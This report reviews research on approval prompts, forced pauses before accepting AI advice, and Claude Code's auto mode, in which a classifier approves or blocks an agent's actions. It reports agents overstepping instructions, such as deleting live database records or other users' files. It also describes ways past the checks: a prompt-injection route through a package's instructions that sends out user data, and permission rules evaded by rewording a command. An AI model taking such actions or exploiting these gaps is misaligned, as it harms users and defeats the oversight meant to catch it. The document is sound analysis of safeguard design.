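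Users of agents therefore need to understand what they are approving, and the redesigned browser warning failed to give users that kind of understanding. A browser warning concerns one site, and a person can safely turn back without knowing what a certificate is. To decide whether an agent should delete a folder, the user has to know what is in it, whether a copy exists and why the agent proposes deleting it. Few users will look for these details. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6 percent of certificate warnings, and Akhawe and Felt recorded no users opening Firefox's "Technical Details". The main text of a prompt should therefore state the consequence, such as "Cancel order 123? You cannot undo this."

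The click-through rate is also harder to interpret for an agent's requests than for malware warnings, where the ideal rate is close to zero. A user who approves 95 percent of an agent's requests may be careless, or the agent may rarely make mistakes. Developers could find out which by planting requests that users should refuse and counting how many they approve, as Vance and colleagues did with dangerous permissions.

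## Forced pauses before a user accepts AI advice

People can click through an approval prompt without thinking about it. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making people work on a decision themselves before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. In AI products, designers use it to reduce overreliance, or following the AI's advice even when it is wrong.

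### An experiment with meal photographs

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing a different ingredient.

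In one forcing design, participants made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen showed "AI is processing the image". In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two plain designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

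| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced users' acceptance of wrong AI advice by 16 percentage points. But users still accepted nearly half of the wrong suggestions, and people with no AI did much better on the same meals. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment can't show whether making users wait works as well as making them answer first.

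Forcing also brought no overall gain. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without it. The gap could be due to chance, but a design that makes people doubt bad advice may make them doubt good advice too.

### Were the effective designs disliked?

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with forcing designs and 3.91 with plain explanations, and their willingness to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64).

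The evidence for the trade-off is mostly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. But the friction may not have annoyed them, since anyone who notices an AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface.

The conflict was clearer among people who enjoy thinking hard, whom psychologists describe as high in need for cognition. The researchers split participants at the median score for this trait. In the high group, forcing cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 77 to 57 percent, but trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. In the low group, acceptance fell from 50 to 37 percent, which could be due to chance, and the ratings did not change reliably.

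Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, because it mainly helps people who already do well. The evidence for this is thin, since the difference between a 20-point fall in one group and a 13-point fall in the other is not large for an experiment of this size, and forcing also helped the low group find the right ingredient. The ratings are a more immediate problem for companies. A company that chose its design by user ratings would, if anything, pick the plain explanation, and it would not learn from those ratings how much more wrong advice its users accepted.

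### Slow algorithms

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found a benefit from the wait itself in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes online and in-person experiments in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with an algorithm's advice. When the advice came more slowly, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". In interviews, participants said they had used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's.

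A slow response can also make an algorithm look worse. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people, who judged slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate and relied on them less. Slowness had the opposite effect for human predictions. General distrust would reduce acceptance of good advice as well as bad, so it can't explain why Park's participants followed good algorithms more.

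### Twitter's request to reconsider

The meal experiment and Park's experiments used tasks the researchers had set. A much larger experiment tested a forced pause on a real product, although it concerned people's own words rather than an AI's advice. For six weeks in 2021, Twitter showed some users a prompt when they were about to post a reply that its classifier rated as offensive. The prompt displayed the reply and let them post, edit or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) compared these users with a control group that never saw the prompt, for a total of 219,052 people across both groups.

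Users posted 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 were less offensive than the original, 3 were more offensive and 60 were about as offensive, including 18 in which the user had disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Revision therefore made about 8 percent of all prompted replies less offensive.

Users who received prompts posted 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than the control group, and their total number of replies did not fall. The reduction was modest partly because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. People in the prompted group posted an average of 5.8 offensive replies each but wrote only about 1.9 that qualified for a prompt. Twitter also limited prompts to two per person per day.

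The prompt's accuracy may have helped, since human reviewers had agreed with the classifier on 95 percent of the replies it would have flagged before the experiment. Even so, the cancellation rate was 11 percent for a user's first prompt and fell with each later one, which is consistent with habituation. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that some users may also have started to reconsider before pressing the button, since prompted users went on to write fewer offensive replies. The experiment did not record whether people liked the prompt, so it can't show whether a pause must be unpopular to be effective.

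### Experiments with language models

More recent experiments with language models support parts of the 2021 result, but those described here don't repeat its comparison. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came closest in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, some with a deliberate error. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

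People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was reliable only when they were compared with people who answered the "what if" question, not with people who had no question. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate verdicts than no question. The tasks' order of difficulty was also reversed in that analysis, with those containing errors appearing easier, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. The experiment doesn't establish that either question reduced overreliance.

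The ratings also differed from the 2021 pattern. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, though answering both did not reliably reduce overreliance. In separate interviews, only one of 12 people preferred no question. Users may therefore like some forced pauses, but their ratings are still a poor guide to which ones reduce overreliance.

Chen and Gero's *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared six kinds of friction in short writing tasks with 24 people. All six increased workload and the time taken, but they also made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own. On average, people finished sooner when they wrote without any AI. Frustration rose least with a design that asked users to draft their own answer first, and about three times as much with one that hid the chatbot's answer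 again after 15 seconds. One participant said the only use of hiding the answer "would be to frustrate" the user.

Some participants got around the friction. When the chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, one person padded theirs with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. Chen and Gero measured how involved participants felt and what they remembered, but they did not plant wrong advice, so they did not measure whether participants caught errors.

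Users can also like friction that makes them worse at checking advice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example that the lock could be installed within a week.

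People who had answered the questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss an error on a topic that a question had covered. The assistant used people's responses to make its answers more personal, which may explain part of the effect. But the result shows that an interruption is not enough to make people check. The questions made them think about what they wanted, not about what the right answer was, as the answer-first design did.

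Highlighting doubtful text is a milder form of friction, because readers can ignore it. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which coloured highlights worked as "speed bumps", though people skimmed when there were too few and found them a burden when there were too many. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested several versions of highlighting with 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions. A language model gave wrong answers to half of the questions.

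Shading individual words by the model's uncertainty made people agree with the model more often. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. No version of the display reliably improved accuracy. People may have relied on the display instead of checking, though the questions may also have been too hard for any display to help.

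*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which showing sources, without a forced pause, made people rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones. Explanations increased reliance on both.

Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was most pronounced among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites other work in which forcing made people defer to the AI more. The evidence supports the 2021 finding that people's ratings don't show which design protects them. It gives less support to claims that forcing generally works or that people always dislike it.

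### Pauses for checking and pauses for thinking

A delay for a safety check and a pause for the user to think can look identical on screen, but they need different designs. The safety check delay only has to last until the classifier finishes, and the user can look away in the meantime. The pause for thought has to last long enough for the user to form an opinion, and it achieves nothing if they spend it on something else.

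A check that takes 0.3 seconds therefore gives the user no useful time to think. Companies also shouldn't present a pause for thought as processing time. The message in the meal experiment was false because the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. It would be honest to tell people to decide on their own answer while they wait.

Streaming probably works against pauses for thought. Suppose a customer asks the online shop's assistant whether to cancel order 123 or wait for it. If the answer begins half a second later with "You should cancel", the customer reads a recommendation before forming a view. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared streamed advice with advice held back until users had given their own answer.

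Chen and Gero cite work by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model could anchor the positions people later considered. On compar:IA, people called the same text incorrect less often when they watched it appear gradually. Chen and colleagues report that, according to Jin and Gong, readers accept word-by-word text more readily because they feel more immersed in it.

The shop could ask "What would you do?" and hide the model's answer until the customer replies. Meanwhile, the model could write its answer and a filter could check all of it. In the earlier example, a 500-token answer took 20.8 seconds to appear when the software held it back for a full check. A customer who spent 20 seconds on their own answer would wait less than a second more. The pause would then give the customer time to think and cover the time needed for the check, but it would also hide the check completely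 from the customer.

### Paternalism and consequential decisions

Critics could object that forced pauses are paternalistic, because adults can decide for themselves how carefully to read advice. Someone choosing a film, for example, may sensibly accept the first suggestion. Users may also abandon a product that demands extra effort. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose using such measures only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that a slow response may be worthwhile for a parole decision but not in a word processor.

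A rough calculation shows how much this restriction matters. In the meal experiment, forcing raised the share of right choices by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Suppose each pause lasts 30 seconds and has the same effect elsewhere. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, users spend about ten and a half minutes waiting for each mistake they avoid. If it is wrong once in a hundred times, they spend more than four hours. Such waits could be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but far too long for a restaurant booking. The calculation leaves out any good advice that people reject because of the pause.

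In the parole example, the official has to pause, but the prisoner suffers if the decision is bad. Making the official think before accepting a risk score protects the prisoner, so it isn't paternalism toward the official. The same is true of Twitter's prompt, which protected the people who would have received the replies and still let users post them.

Software that forces a pause only before consequential decisions needs some way to identify them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that it could take the AI's uncertainty into account. But Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Software that relied on the model's confidence would therefore skip the pause in some of the cases that most need it. A rule based on the stakes, such as the amount of money involved or whether the user can undo the decision, would avoid this problem. It would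 also keep pauses rare enough that people might still pay attention to them.

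## Approval prompts in Claude Code and their replacement

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a developer's own computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. By default, it used to ask for approval before every command and every file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, reports that it also asked before reading files outside the folder where it had started.

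Each prompt gave the user a chance to prevent a mistake, but work stopped until the user answered, so nobody could start a large job and leave it running overnight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who found that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Developers could avoid most prompts by confining Claude Code to a sandbox, an isolated area where commands can do little damage, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability. They could also start a session with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which turned off the prompts without replacing them.

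### A classifier in place of the user

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic released another option, auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. It began as a preview for Team plan customers, and on 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), published on 28 September, reports that a new version had extended the default to every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week.

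Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which Claude Code decides whether an action can go ahead:

1. It applies any rules that the user or their employer has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit most of those in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most commands that change something or use the network.
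4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job.

Auto mode pauses and the prompts come back after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. It resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

The classifier is a blocking check, so auto mode replaces many interruptions with short delays. However, nothing replaced the prompt for edits in the project folder. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits afterwards, because they normally keep earlier versions of their files.

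The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking, and the second reasons at more length about anything the first flagged. In tests reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 6.6 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for much less friction. Because the test of misses included only 52 actions, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

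The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents Claude's explanations from leading it to a bad decision, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching it directly. But it also leaves out facts the classifier may need. If the user says "cancel my job" and Claude picks one from a list, the classifier doesn't receive the list, so it can't tell whether the job belongs to someone else.

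### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. It points out that the same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude proposes for a whole job.

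But a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless or the commands are safe. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 prompts concern a dangerous command. A reviewer who rejected only those two would approve 99.8 percent. Someone who approves 97 percent rejects 30 prompts in 1,000, and those 30 may include both dangerous commands or neither. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could likewise reflect less careful users or safer commands.

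The rejected plans are also inconclusive. Users reject a plan when they want Claude to change it, so many rejections probably express a preference about the work rather than a concern about danger. The rejections do suggest that people read plans. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it is written in ordinary language and comes at a natural break in the work.

Users' settings are better evidence of how they felt about the prompts, and by that measure tolerance was low. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5 percent allowed any command at all, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing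 by about one percentage point a week.

Auto mode can add protection for these users because it suspends the broad rules while it is on, so the classifier reviews commands that would otherwise have run unchecked. Anthropic has not reported whether fewer sessions have bypassed the checks since auto mode became the default. That figure would show whether people who switched off a more disruptive safeguard will use a less disruptive one.

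Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about coding agents' permission requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. More than three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain special privileges. The survey can't show whether they notice dangerous requests.

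### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

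The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

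If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the testers, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is 6 more than the 937 the classifier blocked alone, and the testers would have had to answer every prompt in every session to block those 6.

People also blocked only 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it caught. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 it missed, instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize, which makes a person less useful as a second check.

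Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Habituation would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when that command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

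Even if habituation explains the whole decline, it accounts for only part of the problem, because about 83 percent of the dangerous commands got through early in a session, before anyone had answered 50 prompts. The design of the prompts may also contribute. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line. Even a user who reads the command may find it hard to judge in this form. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of file damage by agents, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside the script run. The paper attributes 31 of the reports to uninformative prompts and 80 to users who had turned on automatic approval.

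### Testers with nothing at stake

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to make auto mode its default, so it had an interest in the result. The research vendor recorded the decisions, but Anthropic commissioned the study and published only a summary, without the list of commands. The summary also gives no false positive rate for the classifier in this study. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent means little without the March figure for harmless actions.

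The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A developer may look harder at a command that could delete a month of their work. The laboratory studies of certificate warnings had the same weakness. But knowing about the evaluation could have made Anthropic's testers more careful than usual.

An independent experiment suggests that people can do much better than 13.6 percent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 American adults who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The prompts described each action in plain language. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve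 every action blocked 59.6 percent of these seven.

These participants also had nothing at stake, because the assistant touched no real accounts, so a lack of stakes can't be the only reason Anthropic's testers did so badly. Plain language, a short session and a larger share of actions worth refusing probably helped Yan's participants. The two studies also measured different things, since Yan's involved actions such as buying an unrequested lounge pass, while Anthropic's involved dangerous commands.

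In a second group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions itself and passed the remaining ten actions, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. People in this group blocked 53.9 percent of those seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful, although a cut from hundreds to a handful might.

A third group set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked the least, about 40 percent, mostly because people approved the actions when the assistant asked. Despite the weaker protection, they rated their control no lower than the other groups did.

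Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, where developers had their own projects to protect. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

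However, the users had chosen the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If other people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because the work is riskier, even if manual review is as good as auto mode's. An experiment that assigned the mode at random would avoid this problem, but Anthropic has not published one.

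These objections weaken the estimate of how badly people review commands, but they do less to defend the prompts as most people used them. The true catch rate would have to be several times higher than the study's for manual approval to match the classifier on commands like these, and a quarter of sessions had no approval step at all.

### Hidden instructions and the missed 11 percent

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But in an August 2026 post, also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he objects that the classifier still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. If an agent attempted ten such commands over a year, and each had an 11 percent chance of getting through, there would be about a 69 percent chance that at least one did.

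By the study's figures, most of the ten would have got through under manual approval. The share of dangerous commands missed falls from 86 percent under manual approval to 11 percent in auto mode, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many before the same number did damage. More attempts are likely, because the agent does more work unattended. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, though this does not necessarily mean it takes nine times as many actions.

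Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as a web page or a software package. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 attacks, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But little of this result can be credited to the classifier, because the models resisted all but 0.09 percent of attempts even with all permission checks bypassed.

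Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A package's instructions tell the agent to download files with a second tool before running the package's tests, and that tool secretly sends the user's data to the attacker. The command looks like an ordinary step in the job. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an outside researcher's report, from later in August, that hidden instructions had got past auto mode in small-sample tests. Willison proposes limiting the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a successful attack can do little harm.

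### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The planted commands in Anthropic's study may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real mistakes, because they were clearly dangerous and replaced a routine prompt. In practice, when an agent goes too far, its action usually helps with the task. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using 128 routine tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't mention that it may delete only the user's own.

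In these tasks, Claude proposed 24 actions outside the permitted limits. The classifier approved 13 of them and blocked 11 (46 percent). It also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37 percent), and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The checkers in two rival products, Codex and Qwen Code, approved even larger shares of the actions they should have blocked. When the researchers resubmitted Claude's 24 actions, the classifier approved 10 on one occasion and 16 on another, so the result for the same action can change.

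Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker made the safeguard much stricter but no better at telling good actions from bad. Misses fell to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the reasoning stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, with 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues got far better results by stating the limits in each request, for example that Claude could delete only files belonging to a named user and project. The classifier then missed 2 of the same 24 actions instead of 16, and wrongful blocks fell from 42 to 2 percent. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action.

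In most of the misses, then, nobody had told the classifier the rule. A user who knew that a colleague owned the files could have refused the deletion, provided the prompt showed whose files they were. Anthropic's testers had little such knowledge because they were working in someone else's environment, so the study left out the main advantage a real user has over a classifier. Without prompts, a user can apply that knowledge only by stating the limits before the agent starts.

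### When to go back to manual review

Anthropic recommends reviewing Claude's actions by hand for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its March article, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. The study does not contradict this, because it measured people clicking through mostly routine prompts, not an engineer checking a few commands on a familiar system.

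The customers in Vorwerck's article set similar limits on auto mode. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for all his coding but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In both cases, someone else would bear the consequences of a mistake.

Users who return to manual mode may overlook that the classifier no longer reviews actions for them. If they switch for safety and then stop reading the prompts, they have less protection than before. They can instead keep auto mode on and write a rule that requires a prompt for certain commands. However, the order in *Permission modes* suggests that the prompt replaces the classifier's decision on those commands instead of adding to it. If so, users do not get the double approval in the study's table, although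 it would have added little there.

These rules can also miss commands they are meant to catch. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a rule that requires a prompt before Claude sends code to a shared repository matches only commands that begin in a certain way. If Claude writes the same command with an extra option near the start, no prompt appears. Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce it. But the software may condense older messages in a long session, which can remove the limit. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to set a rule that forbids the action.

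### What the screen still shows

The prompts were a poor way to catch mistakes, but they showed the user what the agent was about to do. The status bar shows when auto mode is on. When the classifier blocks an action, a notice shows the name of the rule the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". Users can also open a list of recent denials to see the command and let Claude try again.

The classifier's approvals are much less visible. Claude Code may fold commands into a summary line such as "Ran 3 shell commands", which the user has to expand to see the commands themselves. The line doesn't show which commands were risky enough to need the classifier. Background agents have a wider problem with displaying hours of unattended work in this way.

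Many users will rarely see the classifier block anything. At Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included a denial, and in the rest only the status bar showed that a check existed. Anthropic cites the denials as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but a count of denials can't show this because it includes harmless actions blocked by mistake and omits dangerous ones that got through. If the classifier became weaker, users would see fewer denials and might well conclude that Claude had improved.

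A failure is easier to notice when the classifier gives no usable verdict, because Claude Code blocks the action and displays a message. An outage in auto mode therefore delays the user instead of silently removing the protection. An older version of Microsoft's text filter let content through when the filter was down.

Users can still watch the agent and step in. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They can only do this while they are watching the screen and it shows the important commands.

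A technically minded user can also check that the classifier is running. Anthropic's documentation explains how to start a session with a log, have Claude run a harmless command and find the classifier's request in the log. This confirms that the classifier received the command, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands the classifier would miss.

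## Agents that work in the background and what their progress displays leave out

A safety check takes less of a user's attention when the user isn't watching the agent, and many people already leave agents to work alone. Willison wrote in April 2026 that he often left Claude Code sessions for an hour or a day, and that he had 11 open. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm tried a web-browsing agent, and eight wanted to leave it running while they did something else, largely because it was slow.

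Designers try to show continuous progress to users who stay and watch an agent work. AWS's *Optimize streaming responses and time-to-first-token for agent interactions* recommends showing a progress indicator as soon as an agent starts using a tool, so that the user never faces an unexplained pause. It adds that batch jobs have no user-facing time to first token. In background work, a notification replaces the progress bar. It may mean that the job has finished, or that the agent has stopped and needs an answer.

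### A research job and a coding job

Grunde-McLaughlin's studies used Magentic-UI, a research prototype agent from Microsoft. In one task, a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, planned to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The user asked how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

The agent first writes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit. As *Magentic-UI* (2025) explains, the software then tracks progress by counting completed steps. The screen also shows a description of each action, screenshots and a live view of the browser. The agent asks for approval before it does anything irreversible, and it sometimes asks for missing facts. For example, it asked one participant whether the family lived in Washington State, which affects the price. It finishes with an answer and a summary of how it got there.

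Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants affected noticed. The count of completed steps would look the same whether the agent had found the price or guessed it.

Anthropic's Cat Wu told Willison that when Claude Code first came out, she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often said no. Engineers at Nuro now give Claude Code a measurable goal and go home. The agent studies cases that the driving software got wrong, drafts a proposal, runs experiments and tries again. Vorwerck describes one run that lasted from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. In the morning, the engineer found three pull requests (proposed code changes for colleagues to review).

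Questions are harder to handle overnight than progress reports. Before auto mode existed, the same engineer had built a tool that approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to Slack, a workplace messaging service, for a person to decide. A question sent at midnight might wait until morning. In auto mode the classifier decides, so the work usually continues without a person having considered the action.

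A third option is to request tool permissions before the agent starts. Background agents in Claude Code have done this since 27 January 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog. The user is still at the keyboard then, but has to approve the tools without knowing exactly how the agent will use them.

### A two-minute check on a short job and a long one

A two-minute safety check, long enough for a second model to review a whole piece of work, would make the wait for a 30-second answer five times as long but would add only 5 percent to a 40-minute task. The laboratory work that Miller cited suggests that few users would notice a 5 percent change, though it covered only waits of up to 30 seconds.

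How much a delay matters depends on whether the user has to watch the screen, as well as on its length relative to the task. A user who has to watch loses two minutes of work whether the task is short or long. A user who is busy elsewhere and waiting for a notification loses nothing, unless they need the result by a fixed time. Few people start another job while waiting 30 seconds for a short answer, so they have nothing else to do during the check, and their attention drifts after about ten seconds.

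Both advantages of the long task can disappear. If the software repeats the two-minute check at each of 20 steps, the task takes 80 minutes instead of 40. If the check ends in a question, the delay also depends on when the user sees it. For example, if the agent asks a question at minute 10 that takes a few seconds to answer, a user who responds to the notification within five minutes delays the job by at most five minutes, but one who returns at minute 40 delays it by half an hour.

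Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a pause of this kind. If the user has turned off automatic switching to another model, certain flagged requests pause the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model. One false positive at 11 p.m. could leave an agent idle all night. Designers can therefore use slow automatic checks in background jobs, but should limit checks that need a person.

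If the company dropped the two-minute check from the long task, an absent user could tell only from the notification arriving at minute 40 instead of minute 42.

### "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, users of Claude Code objected that it no longer listed the names of files as it read them. By default the screen showed a line such as "Read 3 files", and users had to open a more detailed view to see which ones. Anthropic's record confirms that the display grouped file reads and searches in this way, but its entry for 27 January mentions only that the line would now use the present tense during the work and the past tense afterwards.

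The complaints on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, were mostly about losing the chance to step in. One chief technology officer wanted to see in the first three seconds what Claude was reading, because files with "payment" in their names can belong to unrelated parts of a company's code. Once he knew it was looking in the right place, he would move on to another session. Another user asked what use the number of files was. A third relied on a screen reader, which speaks text aloud, and so could not skim. The new design left this user to choose between "no information" and "all information".

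Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the same discussion that the model available at launch could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, while the current one often ran for minutes, hours or days. He said that listing everything it did could overwhelm a terminal, the plain text window in which many developers use the product. His team had tried the new display internally for more than a month, and he said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

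Anthropic kept the collapsed line as the default but changed the existing "verbose mode" to list file names without most of the other detail. On 17 February it also began to show the current file or search beneath the summary line during the work, which restored some of the lost detail for people who watch. Someone who comes back an hour later still sees only the summary unless they open the details.

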